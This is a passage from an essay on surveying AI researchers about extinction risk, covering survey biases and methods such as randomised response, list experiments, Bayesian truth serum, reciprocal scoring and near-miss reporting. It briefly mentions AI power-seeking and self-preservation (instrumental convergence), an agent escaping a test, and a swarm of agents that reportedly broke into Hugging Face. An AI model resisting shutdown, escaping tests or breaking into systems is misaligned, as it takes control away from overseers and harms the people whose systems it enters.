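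O'Donovan and colleagues emailed 99,516 people who had posted AI papers online between 2020 and early 2024. They analysed 4,260 questionnaires from June and July 2024, 3,718 of which included an answer to the question about worries. Their reported response rate of 7.6 percent counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but they analysed answers from only 4.3 percent of the people they invited.

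The 3 percent is the share of people who named extinction as their top worry, while AI Impacts' 5 percent is the probability that a typical respondent gave to an extremely bad outcome. Suppose 100 researchers all put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and the chance that AI will seriously mislead voters at 90 percent. If they all worry most about the more likely harm, none will name extinction, even though their median probability of extinction is 5 percent.

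However, extinction would be far worse than a misleading election campaign. A 5 percent chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, which hardly any other worry about AI could match. If researchers worried in proportion to expected deaths and believed their 5 percent estimates, most of them should have named extinction. Either they, like most people, don't worry in that way, or many who write "5 percent" don't have much confidence in it. The two surveys don't show which, but they are a reason not to treat 5 percent as a carefully considered estimate.

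The surveys also differed in whether they mentioned extinction. AI Impacts named it and asked for a number, while O'Donovan and colleagues asked an open-ended question, so respondents had to raise extinction themselves. The open-ended question is better for learning what researchers already think about, and the direct one for learning what they believe once they have considered extinction. Neither question is neutral. Even the open-ended one, which asked what worried respondents most, assumes that something does, although 1.4 percent replied that nothing did.

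The 3.4 percent for existential risk also depends on how O'Donovan and colleagues sorted the answers. They had separate categories for "alignment and control" (4.0 percent), advanced AI (2.0 percent), unspecified fears about safety (1.6 percent) and human disempowerment (1.0 percent). Combined with existential risk, these total 12 percent, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. That would rank the group above malicious use alone. Other worries can also be grouped, and nearly 25 percent of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

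In the AI Impacts survey, at least 38 percent of researchers put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more. If the same share of the researchers here would have done so, more than two-thirds of that group named some other worry, even if we accept the generous total of 12 percent who named catastrophe. A researcher who talks in public about misinformation may therefore be talking about their main concern, and still give a high probability of catastrophe when asked.

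Among researchers who thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was inevitable, 5 percent named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of those who didn't think so. O'Donovan and colleagues also cite a survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Many researchers who didn't mention extinction in 2024 may simply have thought that nobody was close to building anything that could cause it. AI has improved greatly since then, so the same people might answer differently now.

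On the Responsible AI UK website, the UCL team called the 3 percent figure "a clear corrective to the media hype surrounding existential risk". The figure shows that news coverage focused mostly on extinction poorly reflects what researchers worry about most, but not that anyone who warns of extinction is exaggerating. Three percent of AI researchers is still thousands of people, so even extensive coverage of their warnings could quote only people who were sincere.

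### Leading questions and missing respondents

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the same association, was one of about 20,000 researchers AI Impacts invited to take part in its 2023 survey, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and argued that asking people for a probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI poses an extinction threat. O'Donovan and colleagues make the related complaint that treating researchers as forecasters hides how uncertain and varied their views are. They also point out that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk.

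Grace replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings had led people to underestimate how robust the survey was. Every respondent got two kinds of question about catastrophe. The five-outcome question gave human flourishing as much room as extinction, and it produced the same 5 percent median as two of the three direct versions. This is a good answer to the charge that one loaded question created the result. It doesn't fully answer Dietterich, because even the five-outcome question gave extinction as its example of a bad outcome. The complaint about hidden disagreement is less convincing, since AI Impacts published how widely the answers varied.

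A more serious problem is that people find it hard to put numbers on rare events. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is very unlikely but not impossible could write 5 percent, 1 percent or 0.01 percent without feeling much difference. Five percent is a convenient small number, which might help explain why it came up in 2016, 2022 and 2023 even though AI changed so much over that period.

A Delphi study can steady such judgements. Experts answer in rounds and usually see a summary of the group's answers before revising their own. MIT Sloan reports that in one such study of 272 international experts, the estimates for catastrophic AI risks were far above the levels that safety standards normally allow. The rounds give experts time to think, but the experts also learn what the others believe, so some may move towards the group for the same reasons that Scharfstein and Stein's investment managers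 did.

Dietterich's refusal illustrates a further difficulty. If many sceptics read the questions and declined to answer, a survey would overstate how worried the field is. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) doubted the value of any survey with a 15 percent response rate and suspected that unconcerned researchers had been less likely to open it, but acknowledged that AI Impacts had taken steps to limit the problem.

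If researchers who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more were twice as likely to respond as everyone else, their true share would be roughly 23 to 34 percent, instead of the 38 to 51 percent in the results. A large minority of the field would still have estimates close to Geoffrey Hinton's or above. Such researchers would be rare only if they had been many times more likely to respond than everyone else.

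The bias could also run the other way. Employees of frontier labs have signed confidentiality agreements and may avoid questionnaires about their work, even if they are frightened. The UCL survey had a lower response rate and could be just as inaccurate. Because it asked about the responsibilities of AI researchers, it may have attracted people who care more about bias and privacy than about extinction.

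### Familiarity with the arguments

Some researchers who say nothing about catastrophic risk may know little about the arguments for it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 people with training or experience in machine learning, about 10 percent of the 1,090 who were emailed. Two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16 percent worked in industry and 9 percent were safety researchers.

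Field asked respondents how well they knew several concepts from AI safety research. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. This is the idea that an AI would tend to seek power and self-preservation whatever its goals. Another concept was scalable oversight, which covers ways to supervise AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew this concept well, 15 percent agreed that people could always turn off an AI that behaved badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

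Field concludes that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. The causation may also run the other way, since people who are already worried have more reason to read about AI safety. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was also weak, at −0.23, so familiarity with the concept accounted for only about 5 percent of the variation in opinion.

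Field's own experiment gives the theory little support. Respondents read one of four short passages chosen at random, including an explanation of the alignment problem by Stuart Russell and a magazine article that avoided the subject of extinction. Their opinions hardly changed, whichever passage they read. However, a passage that takes less than five minutes to read is a weak test, and only 87 people reached the final part of the survey.

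If Field is even partly right, some academics are silent about catastrophe because they have never considered it closely. Stigma could still contribute indirectly if students avoid the subject because their supervisors look down on it. A confidential survey would record these students as unconcerned.

Seventy-seven percent of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. A researcher who holds both views could sincerely give one reporter a worried quotation and another a dismissive one without changing their mind.

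Support for safety research doesn't show that researchers fear catastrophe. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reported that 68 percent of machine-learning researchers wanted the field to give AI safety a higher priority, up from 47 percent in 2016. The definition they saw included making systems more robust and trustworthy, which a researcher with no fear of extinction would also want. In the survey that Sandle reported in November 2026, more than half of the researchers favoured a much stronger measure, slowing or stopping frontier development. But a person could want a slowdown to protect jobs or improve security, so this result doesn't show how likely they think catastrophe is either.

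### Safety researchers, named and unnamed

Confidential estimates are much higher among people who work on AI risk. In 2021 Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, sent two questions to about 117 people in the field, and 44 replied. Their median estimate was 20 percent for an existential catastrophe caused by too little technical safety research, and 30 percent for one caused by AI systems not doing what the people deploying them intended. Both figures are several times the 5 percent typical of AI Impacts' respondents, though selection could account for all of the difference.

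One commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* had predicted lower results, partly on the basis of earlier estimates, and suggested possible reasons for the error. These included chance, respondents being influenced by knowing that Bensinger was asking, and "publicity/attribution selecting for lower estimates", meaning that people with high estimates may have been less willing to publish them under their own names.

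If that happened, the public estimates would be too low even though everyone who gave one was sincere. But this was one commenter's guess, and the commenter thought each of these effects was probably small. The questions also differed. An earlier survey of people at a conference on global catastrophic risks had asked only about human extinction from superintelligent AI by 2100, which leaves out later catastrophes and those that stop short of extinction. Bensinger's employer was also well known for its pessimism, so some respondents may have hesitated to send him a low estimate, the opposite of the usual stigma against high ones.

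A more recent poll, *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, covered people at a 2026 summit on existential risk. Its published results come from the 59 respondents who agreed to share their answers. If any others refused, the organisers may hold the best evidence so far on whether people with high risk estimates are less willing to make them public, because they could compare the two groups' answers.

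One reader objected to describing the results as the views of the field's leaders. The reader said the organisers chose guests partly for agreeing with a particular set of ideas, told them to read memos by prominent supporters of those ideas, and then polled them. The reader guessed that the guests represented about 30 percent of thinking on the subject. A poll like this could make a community look more united than it is. If worried colleagues penalise optimists, the optimists may also be missing from the guest list, and even a confidential poll would then miss their views.

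### Frontier labs and other employers

Nobody seems to have published a confidential poll of frontier-lab staff, although they have the most money at stake and the best view of new models. In July 2026, 1,386 of them publicly signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of a real risk that AI development could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. It asks the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately slowing it down.

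The petition shows that many lab employees will express concern under their own names, but not how many others share that concern. Anthropic alone had about 5,300 employees by November, so the signatories were a minority of the companies' combined staff. Some of those who didn't sign will have disagreed, some will have feared their managers, and some will never have opened the link. People with very different estimates of the risk could also sign, because they were asking only for the option to slow down, not for a slowdown.

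Surveys that cover industry more widely suggest that company researchers are somewhat less worried than academics, even when they answer in confidence. O'Donovan and colleagues found that researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. They were also more likely to name hype as their greatest worry (7 percent, compared with 4 percent of other researchers). In Field's survey, respondents rated their agreement with the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, with 5 meaning strong agreement. The average was 3.57 in industry, 3.27 among academics and 1.57 among safety researchers. The averages for industry and safety research come from fewer than 20 people each, so the small difference between industry and academia could easily be due to chance. The safety researchers' average was much lower, but most of them came from the fellowship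 programme that funded the survey.

If salaries and the threat of dismissal only stopped company researchers from speaking in public, their confidential answers should be about as worried as those of academics. The surveys offer weak evidence that they are less worried, which could be due to selection, self-deception, or some researchers distrusting the promise of confidentiality. But most people in industry don't work at a frontier lab, and the lab staff who speak publicly tend to sound more worried than the average academic.

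The surveys provide less evidence about seniority. O'Donovan and colleagues compared answers by gender and type of employer but not by career stage, and Field recorded years of experience but did not compare the risk estimates of junior and senior researchers. This omission is significant because it would be some evidence of stigma if students were privately more worried than professors but no more outspoken in public.

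Gender and research interests affect which harms people name. Eight percent of women worried most about bias, compared with 4 percent of men. Almost nobody in a firm named environmental damage. One might expect people whose employers run the data centres to overlook this harm, but only 2 percent of university researchers named it.

### Which gaps are real

The best-established gap is between safety researchers and other AI researchers. Safety researchers give much higher estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe, even in confidential surveys, where they have less to gain by sounding alarmed. There is also good evidence that the subjects that dominate news coverage differ from the worries that most researchers put first. Both gaps could exist even if everyone stated their views accurately.

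It is still only an inference that the same researchers say different things in private and in public. The available evidence points towards reticence. The commenter on Bensinger's survey suspected that people with high estimates were less willing to publish them, and Jacob Coxon reported that executives sounded calmer in the press. Both were talking about people who already took the risk seriously, so even if they are right, the average academic may not be hiding anything. The optimists who gave at least a 5 percent chance of disaster might be a better group to study, because they could easily leave the worrying part of their view out of an interview.

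No survey has tested whether researchers give higher estimates in public than in confidence. The confidential answers do make some public warnings seem less unusual, though. Many people took Evan Hubinger's estimate of above 10 percent for marketing, but more than a third of AI Impacts' respondents had given at least 10 percent in 2023, privately and with no marketing purpose. However, Hubinger's estimate covered the next ten years, while the respondents were considering a century or more, so his is considerably more alarming.

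## Methods for getting sincere answers about AI risk

A researcher who fills in a confidential questionnaire about AI risk still has to trust the people who sent it. Statisticians have devised ways to protect respondents who lack that trust, and economists have devised ways to pay people for honest answers. Each method addresses only some of the pressures on researchers, and several make the results less precise, which is a serious drawback when the people of most interest work for a handful of companies.

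### Anonymity in a small field

Anonymity removes the fear that an employer, funder or colleague will punish a particular answer. In an anonymous survey, even the organisers can't connect answers to people. In a confidential survey they can, but they promise not to reveal who said what. Neither method makes the results less precise, because every answer is used as given. The main surveys of AI researchers have relied on promises of anonymity or confidentiality.

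Whether a promise of anonymity works depends on what respondents believe. Blair, Coppock and Moor argue in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (2020) that people shade their answer to a sensitive question only if they have someone in mind whose reaction matters, think that person could learn or guess their answer, think they know which answer that person wants, and expect to suffer for giving a different one. Anonymity is meant to convince people that nobody could learn their answer. But an OpenAI employee who knows that the company's security team asked colleagues to unlock their phones may not believe any promise about who will see their answers.

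Researchers who worry that their survey answers could be traced to them may be right. Suppose 200 people work on safety at one lab, and a questionnaire asks for their gender, career stage and the country where they took their first degree. If 30 percent are women, a quarter are at each career stage and a tenth studied in a given country, only one or two women would match a given set of answers (200 × 0.3 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 1.5), and a manager could work out who they are. Written comments can identify people even faster, for example if someone mentions a test that only their team ran.

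Survey organisers can protect respondents by asking for fewer personal details, having somebody outside the field hold the data, and publishing results only for groups of ten or more. Group results still reveal each member's answer if everyone in the group gave the same one. But if organisers don't ask about career stage, nobody can find out whether students are privately more worried than professors.

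### Randomised response

In *Randomized Response* (1965), Warner proposed a way to protect respondents even from the person asking the questions. Warner's respondents used a spinner, but a survey of AI researchers could use a ten-sided die. Each researcher rolls the die where nobody else can see it. If it shows 1 to 7, they consider the statement "I think the chance that AI causes human extinction is at least 10 percent". If it shows 8 to 10, they consider the opposite, "I think the chance is below 10 percent". They then say only whether their statement is true of them. A "yes" could come from a worried researcher who rolled a 3 or an unworried one who rolled a 9.

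Nobody can tell which, but the organisers can still estimate how many people are worried. Let π be the share who are worried, q the chance of getting the sensitive statement, and L the share who answer "yes". Worried people say "yes" with probability q and the others with probability 1 − q, so

L = πq + (1 − π)(1 − q)

Solving for π gives

π = (L + q − 1) ÷ (2q − 1)

If q is 0.7 and 46 percent of respondents say "yes", the estimate is (0.46 + 0.7 − 1) ÷ (1.4 − 1) = 0.16 ÷ 0.4 = 0.4, or 40 percent.

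The die makes the estimate less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error of L is √(0.46 × 0.54 ÷ 1,000), or about 1.6 percentage points, and dividing by 0.4 gives a standard error of 3.9 points for the estimate. A direct question that everyone answered honestly would have a standard error of 1.5 points. The randomised survey would need about 6,500 respondents to match that precision.

The choice of q trades privacy against precision. At q = 0.5 the answers carry no information about individuals or the group, and at q = 1 the method is just a direct question. At q = 0.7, if 40 percent of researchers are worried, a "yes" raises the probability that a particular person is worried from 40 to 61 percent, and a "no" lowers it to 22 percent. AI researchers can do this calculation themselves, and some may decide that a "yes" would still reveal too much to an employer.

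Warner calculated when the noise added by randomising is worth accepting. Suppose 60 percent of 1,000 people belong to a sensitive group. If one in ten members would deny it when asked directly, the direct estimate will be about 6 points too low. With q at 0.7, the randomised method then has a mean squared error (the average squared distance from the truth) 40 percent as large as the direct question's. If one in twenty would deny it, the direct question does better, because the extra noise outweighs the bias. Nobody knows how many worried AI researchers would deny being worried, so it isn't obvious which method to use on them.

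A single cut-off at 10 percent also loses a lot of information. Warner pointed out that respondents could give a separate randomised answer for each of several categories, such as "below 1 percent" and "above 50 percent", but this would add noise to every category.

### List experiments

A list experiment estimates how many people hold a sensitive view without asking anyone about that view on its own. The organisers randomly divide respondents into two groups. Each person in the control group gets a list of, say, four harmless statements ("I have taught an undergraduate course", "I have worked for a start-up") and reports how many are true, without saying which. Each person in the treatment group gets the same four plus a fifth, "I think the chance that AI causes human extinction is at least 10 percent". Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the difference between their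 average counts estimates the share of people who agree with the fifth statement. If the treatment group averages 2.35 and the control group 2.10, the estimate is 25 percent.

With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is √(1 ÷ 500 + 1 ÷ 500), or about 0.063. The margin of error is therefore about 12 percentage points either way, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 13 to 37 percent.

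The protection also fails when someone in the treatment group says that all five statements are true, because that answer reveals their view on extinction. Organisers therefore choose harmless statements that rarely go together, which also reduces the noise.

Blair and colleagues calculated that a typical list experiment has about 14 times the variance of a direct question, so it would need 28,000 people to be as precise as a direct question put to 2,000. Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement on one of them, roughly halves the variance. Measuring the gap between direct answers and list estimates, which is what matters here, is even harder. With 1,000 people, a study has an 80 percent chance of detecting the gap only if it exceeds 16 points. By the same arithmetic, a survey the size of AI Impacts' 2023 one could detect a gap of about 10 points.

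Blair and colleagues compared list experiments with direct questions in 264 cases and found that the bias in direct answers was typically under 10 percentage points. They found almost no bias in answers about prejudice, but people did overstate their support for authoritarian governments. If AI researchers hide their views about as much as people in these studies did, most list experiments would miss it. The method is close to useless for a group of a few hundred people, such as the safety staff at one lab.

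The main surveys of AI researchers have not used list experiments or dice-based randomized response to protect answers to their questions about catastrophe. Neither method would reveal a worry that researchers feel pressure not to admit even to themselves. As Blair and colleagues note, a list experiment does not hide an answer from the person giving it.

### A test against a real vote

Most studies of these methods can't show which one is accurate, because the true answers are unknown. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro, in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, avoided this problem by asking people how they had voted in a referendum, where the actual result was known. The 2011 Mississippi referendum was on an amendment declaring that life begins at conception. A poll the day before found that only 44 percent of likely voters planned to oppose it,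 but 57.6 percent voted against it. Many people had apparently been unwilling to tell a pollster that they would vote "no".

Rosenfeld and colleagues telephoned 2,655 people who, according to public records, had voted in that election, and asked about the amendment in several ways. In their version of randomised response, people tossed a coin and had to say "yes" if it came up heads, or answer truthfully whether they had voted "yes" if it came up tails. Of those who answered, 68.5 percent said "yes". Heads accounts for 50 points of that. The other 18.5 points come from the half who got tails, which implies that 37 percent had voted "yes" and 63 percent "no".

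The table gives the simplest estimate from each method, based on the people who gave a usable answer.

| Method | Estimated "no" vote | Gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 40% | 19% |
| List experiment | 44% | 2% |
| Randomised response | 63% | 13% |
| Official result in the same counties | 65% | |

After adjusting for differences between those who answered and those who didn't, Rosenfeld and colleagues again found that randomised response was less biased than the list experiment, which was less biased than the direct question. Earlier studies had found that randomised response confused people and worked worse than list experiments, but several of those studies had no true figure to check their estimates against.

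Some respondents in Mississippi also seemed confused. They practised the coin method on the question of whether they had voted. All of them had, so everyone should have said "yes" whatever the coin showed, but about 8 percent said "no". Some people may say "no" to any question that makes them uneasy. In Mississippi that habit would have made the method look better than it was, because "no" was the embarrassing vote. Rosenfeld and colleagues checked for this and found no sign of it. In a survey asking whether researchers think extinction is at least 10 percent likely, the same habit would make them look calmer than they are.

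The study deliberately used counties where the "no" vote was higher than their politics would predict, so people there probably had more to hide. It is good evidence that randomised response can work when many people are hiding something, but it doesn't show how many AI researchers are doing so.

### Paying for surprisingly common answers

In 2004 Drazen Prelec, of MIT, published a method called the Bayesian truth serum, which pays people for honest answers even if nobody can ever check them. Each respondent answers a question and also predicts what share of the others will give each answer. The organisers then pay them according to a score:

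Score = ln(x̄ₖ ÷ ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ ÷ x̄ⱼ)

Here k is the answer the respondent gave, and x̄ₖ is the share of people who gave it. ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share. The sum runs over all possible answers j, and yⱼ is the respondent's own prediction of the share who gave answer j. α is a positive number that sets how much the predictions count. The part with the sum is highest, at zero, when the respondent's predictions are exactly right. The other part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted.

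To see why this favours honesty, suppose everyone starts out thinking it equally likely that 60 percent or 20 percent of AI researchers are privately worried. A worried researcher takes their own worry as evidence for the higher figure. By Bayes' rule, they give that figure a 75 percent chance of being right, and so predict that half of their colleagues will say "worried". An unworried researcher predicts that 33 percent will.

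If 60 percent of researchers are worried and everyone answers honestly, the geometric mean of the predictions is about 43 percent. "Worried" is then surprisingly common, and anyone who gives that answer scores 0.34. If only 20 percent are worried, the answer is less common than predicted and scores −0.59. The table shows each researcher's expected score before they know which percentage is true.

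| Researcher | Expected score for "worried" | Expected score for "not worried" |
|---|---|---|
| Privately worried | 0.11 | −0.19 |
| Privately not worried | −0.28 | 0.05 |

Both researchers do best by telling the truth, even though the worried one doesn't know whether theirs is the majority view. A prize for giving the most common answer would instead encourage people to herd, as the experts in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model do.

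Prelec's proof assumes that everyone starts with the same beliefs about how opinions might be distributed, and that people who hold the same view draw the same conclusion from holding it. It also assumes that there are enough respondents that no single one can noticeably change the averages, and that each person expects the others to be honest and wants the highest possible score.

AI researchers probably violate the assumption about starting beliefs, since someone who works among safety researchers and someone at a company selling chatbots have met very different samples of the field. An even bigger obstacle is that the method doesn't hide anyone's answer, so the payment has to outweigh whatever respondents fear or hope their answer will bring. A $100 bonus won't sway a lab employee who thinks a leaked answer could cost them millions in shares. The method would work better in an anonymous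 survey, where the main remaining problems are carelessness and a mild wish to give the respectable answer.

Bayesian truth serum asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then rewards answers that prove more common than predicted. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) offers some evidence that this helps, citing a 2017 study by Frank and colleagues in which the method made people more honest online. Nobody seems to have published a survey of AI researchers that used it to score answers about extinction. Asking for the predictions would be useful even without payment. If 40 percent of researchers were worried but typically guessed that only 15 percent of their colleagues were, many of them might be waiting for somebody else to speak first.

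### Why nobody can collect on extinction

When a question will eventually have a known answer, a simpler way to reward honesty is to score forecasts with a "proper" scoring rule, which gives forecasters their best expected score when they state the probability they believe. One such rule is the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and outcome. Someone who thinks an event is 10 percent likely and says so has an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1², or 0.09. The expected penalty rises to 0.13 if they say 30 percent, and to 0.098 if they say 1 percent. The gain from honesty is small when the event is unlikely, so a modest wish to sound calm could outweigh it.

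A prediction market rewards the same kind of honesty through trade. If a contract that pays $1 when an event happens sells for 10 cents, anyone who thinks the event is more than 10 percent likely can expect to profit by buying it. Traders can stay anonymous, so their employers need not know what they think. But the price mixes everyone's opinions, weighted by how much money they put in, and doesn't show what any one group of researchers believes.

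Scoring rules and prediction markets both fail for extinction. Forecasters can be scored only if people survive, and in that case the best forecast of extinction was zero, so a rule that normally rewards honesty would reward everyone for saying "0 percent". In a market, a contract that pays out on extinction is worthless to any buyer. A contract that pays out on survival is no better, because it is worth the same as an ordinary bond, which is also useful only if people survive to spend the money.

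Accurate forecasts of distant events that people would survive are a little easier to reward, but the wait weakens the incentive. At 5 percent interest, a $1 prize paid in 2100 is worth less than 3 cents today. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, a review of past attempts, found that incentives for accuracy had usually been unclear or weak.

### Scoring the near future instead

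One substitute is to score forecasters on near-term events. Tereick's *Creating short term proxies for long term forecasts* argues that such events can help evaluate forecasters, give them feedback and encourage them to gather information. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends groups of early warning signs that are each closely related to the long-term danger but not to each other, so that each adds new information.

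These signs can also test whether researchers sincerely hold their long-term risk estimates, high or low. Suppose a researcher puts the chance of an AI catastrophe this century at 20 percent. They also see a 25 percent chance that an AI agent will cause more than $1 billion of damage by 2030, and say that this would raise their estimate to 50 percent. To be consistent, they must lower their estimate to 10 percent if it doesn't happen, since 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 10 = 20. If 2030 passes without such damage and they still say 20 percent, they should be able to point to something else that changed their mind.

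According to *The forecasting proficiency test*, whose author took part in the project that first identified superforecasters, it takes about 100 questions to tell skill from lucky guesses, so building a reliable score takes patience.

A good score on questions that already have answers may not reveal much about whose estimate of extinction risk is right. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and experts, including AI specialists, made forecasts over periods from a few years to the end of the century. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers. The experts, who were more worried about AI in the long run, had given an average probability of 24.6 percent to the AI progress that occurred on four tests, and the superforecasters 9.7 percent.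 But across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and people's accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. More of the questions will have answers in 2030.

### Predicting what other people will predict

In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide good forecasters into two groups and reward each person for accurately predicting the other group's median forecast. The organisers don't have to wait for the outcome, so they can pay the winners the next day, even for a question about 2100. If everyone expects the other group to study the question carefully and report honestly, the best way to predict its answer is to do the same.

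In 2021, Karger and colleagues tested whether people forecast as accurately when rewarded for matching a panel's forecasts as when rewarded for matching real outcomes. They used questions that would soon have answers, such as oil prices, the weather and Covid cases at the end of that month, and randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win $100 for being closest to the real outcomes, and another for being closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters. The third entered a lottery in which accuracy made no difference. On the main measure, the first two groups were equally accurate, and both did better than the lottery group. On a second measure, which covered each person's whole range of likely outcomes, the group matching the panel did slightly worse than the group matching real outcomes.

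This is encouraging, but the panel had good reason to know about oil prices, and its members were trying to be right. For AI risk, a forecaster may expect the other group to be biased. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 15 percent, but expects the other group to say 3 percent, will win by writing 3 percent. If everyone reasons this way, the method reproduces the reticence it was meant to remove. Karger and colleagues recommend using forecasters with strong track records, whom the others will trust to be unbiased, but nobody has a track record of forecasting extinction.

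Reciprocal scoring also gives people a reason to ignore anything the other group doesn't know. Karger and colleagues suggest large teams that share information. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10 percent chance of finding a fact, there is only a 0.5 percent chance that all of them will miss it. A large team helps with an obscure newspaper article but not with a secret test result inside a frontier lab, which no outsider can find. The method would therefore discard much of the knowledge that makes lab employees worth asking. Forecasters may also guess lazily, or friends on opposite teams may agree on their answers in advance.

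The 2022 tournament asked participants, including AI specialists, to predict other people's forecasts. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts. These believers also made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and four months of debate hardly changed anyone's mind. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for confirming evidence more freely when the result is less likely to embarrass them. But believers in AI risk may simply expect the danger to come later.

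The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that people who were better at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This does not show that they were right about extinction. Most people assume that others think somewhat as they do, so anyone whose own view is close to the median will find the median easy to guess. About half of the participants were superforecasters, whose estimates were generally low, so other people with low estimates had an advantage.

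### Reports of near misses

Aviation has a way to learn what frightened employees know without asking them to estimate a probability. In December 1974 the crew of an airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction and flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

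In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects accounts of near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for it, but NASA runs it, because pilots would not confide in the regulator that could take away their licences. NASA's staff may call the person for more information, then remove identifying details and publish the lesson. The regulator does not use the reports to punish people, except for crimes and accidents. It also waives the penalty for many accidental violations if the person sent in a report within ten days.

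A similar system for AI would let lab staff tell an independent body, which could not punish them, that an agent had escaped from a test or that a manager had skipped an evaluation. This would ease the fear of dismissal. It would also avoid the difficulty of judging anyone's p(doom), because engineers can check an account of what happened. No such system seems to exist for staff across the frontier labs, and setting one up would require either the companies or a law to exempt the reports from confidentiality agreements.

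It would also be harder to hide who sent a report. There are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but very few people could have described the swarm of OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face. The independent body could hold back a report until a second lab had a similar problem, at the risk of warning everyone else too late. The number of reports also couldn't be used to measure how common the problems are, because if it doubled, the labs might have become more dangerous, or more employees might have heard about the system.

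### An experiment to measure the gap

None of these methods directly measures how much researchers change their answers when other people can see them, but a randomised experiment could. The organisers would ask a large number of AI researchers whether they think the chance that AI causes human extinction this century is at least 10 percent. A randomly chosen half would know that their answers would be published online with their names, and the other half would answer anonymously. Random assignment would make the two groups' private views the same on average, so a large difference between their answers would have to come from the publicity. If fewer people in the named group said yes, that would be evidence of reticence, and if more did, that would be evidence of a public reward for alarm.

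Everyone would have to agree to take part before learning which group they were in. Otherwise, worried researchers might drop out when they learned that their names would appear, and the named group would look calm because they had left. But the most frightened people may refuse to take part at all if asked first, and then the experiment would underestimate the gap between the groups.

The sample size depends on how small a gap the organisers want to detect. If the true shares are p₁ and p₂, the usual standard (an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, and a 5 percent chance of a false positive) requires, in each group, about

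7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a fall from 40 percent in the anonymous group to 30 percent in the named group would require about 350 people per group, or 700 in total. Detecting a fall from 40 to 35 percent would require about 1,470 per group. If 15 percent of people responded, as in AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the smaller study would need about 4,700 invitations and the larger one almost 20,000, roughly as many as AI Impacts sent. The response rate would probably be lower, since many people would not risk having their name published.

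If the organisers doubted that researchers would trust ordinary anonymity, they could give the protected group the ten-sided die instead. Detecting the 10-point gap would then take almost 1,400 people per group, about four times as many.

The overall result could also hide opposite effects in different groups. If publicity lowered the worried share by 10 points among academics and raised it by 10 points among an equal number of safety researchers, the average gap would be zero. To detect both effects, the organisers would need about 700 people from each group, and they might struggle to recruit that many safety researchers. Frontier-lab employees would be even harder to recruit, because their employers might forbid them to take part.

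A gap between named and anonymous answers would not prove that the named group was insincere. People may think harder about an answer that colleagues will read, and anonymous respondents can exaggerate without having to defend their answers. The organisers should include a question that nobody has much reason to answer insincerely, such as when a robot will fold laundry as well as a person can. If naming respondents changed those answers just as much, carefulness would be a better explanation than fear or ambition.

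The organisers would also have to publish the names of the half of the researchers who were told their answers would be public. Keeping those answers private would be kinder, but once the field found out, researchers would have less reason to believe the next survey that promised anonymity.
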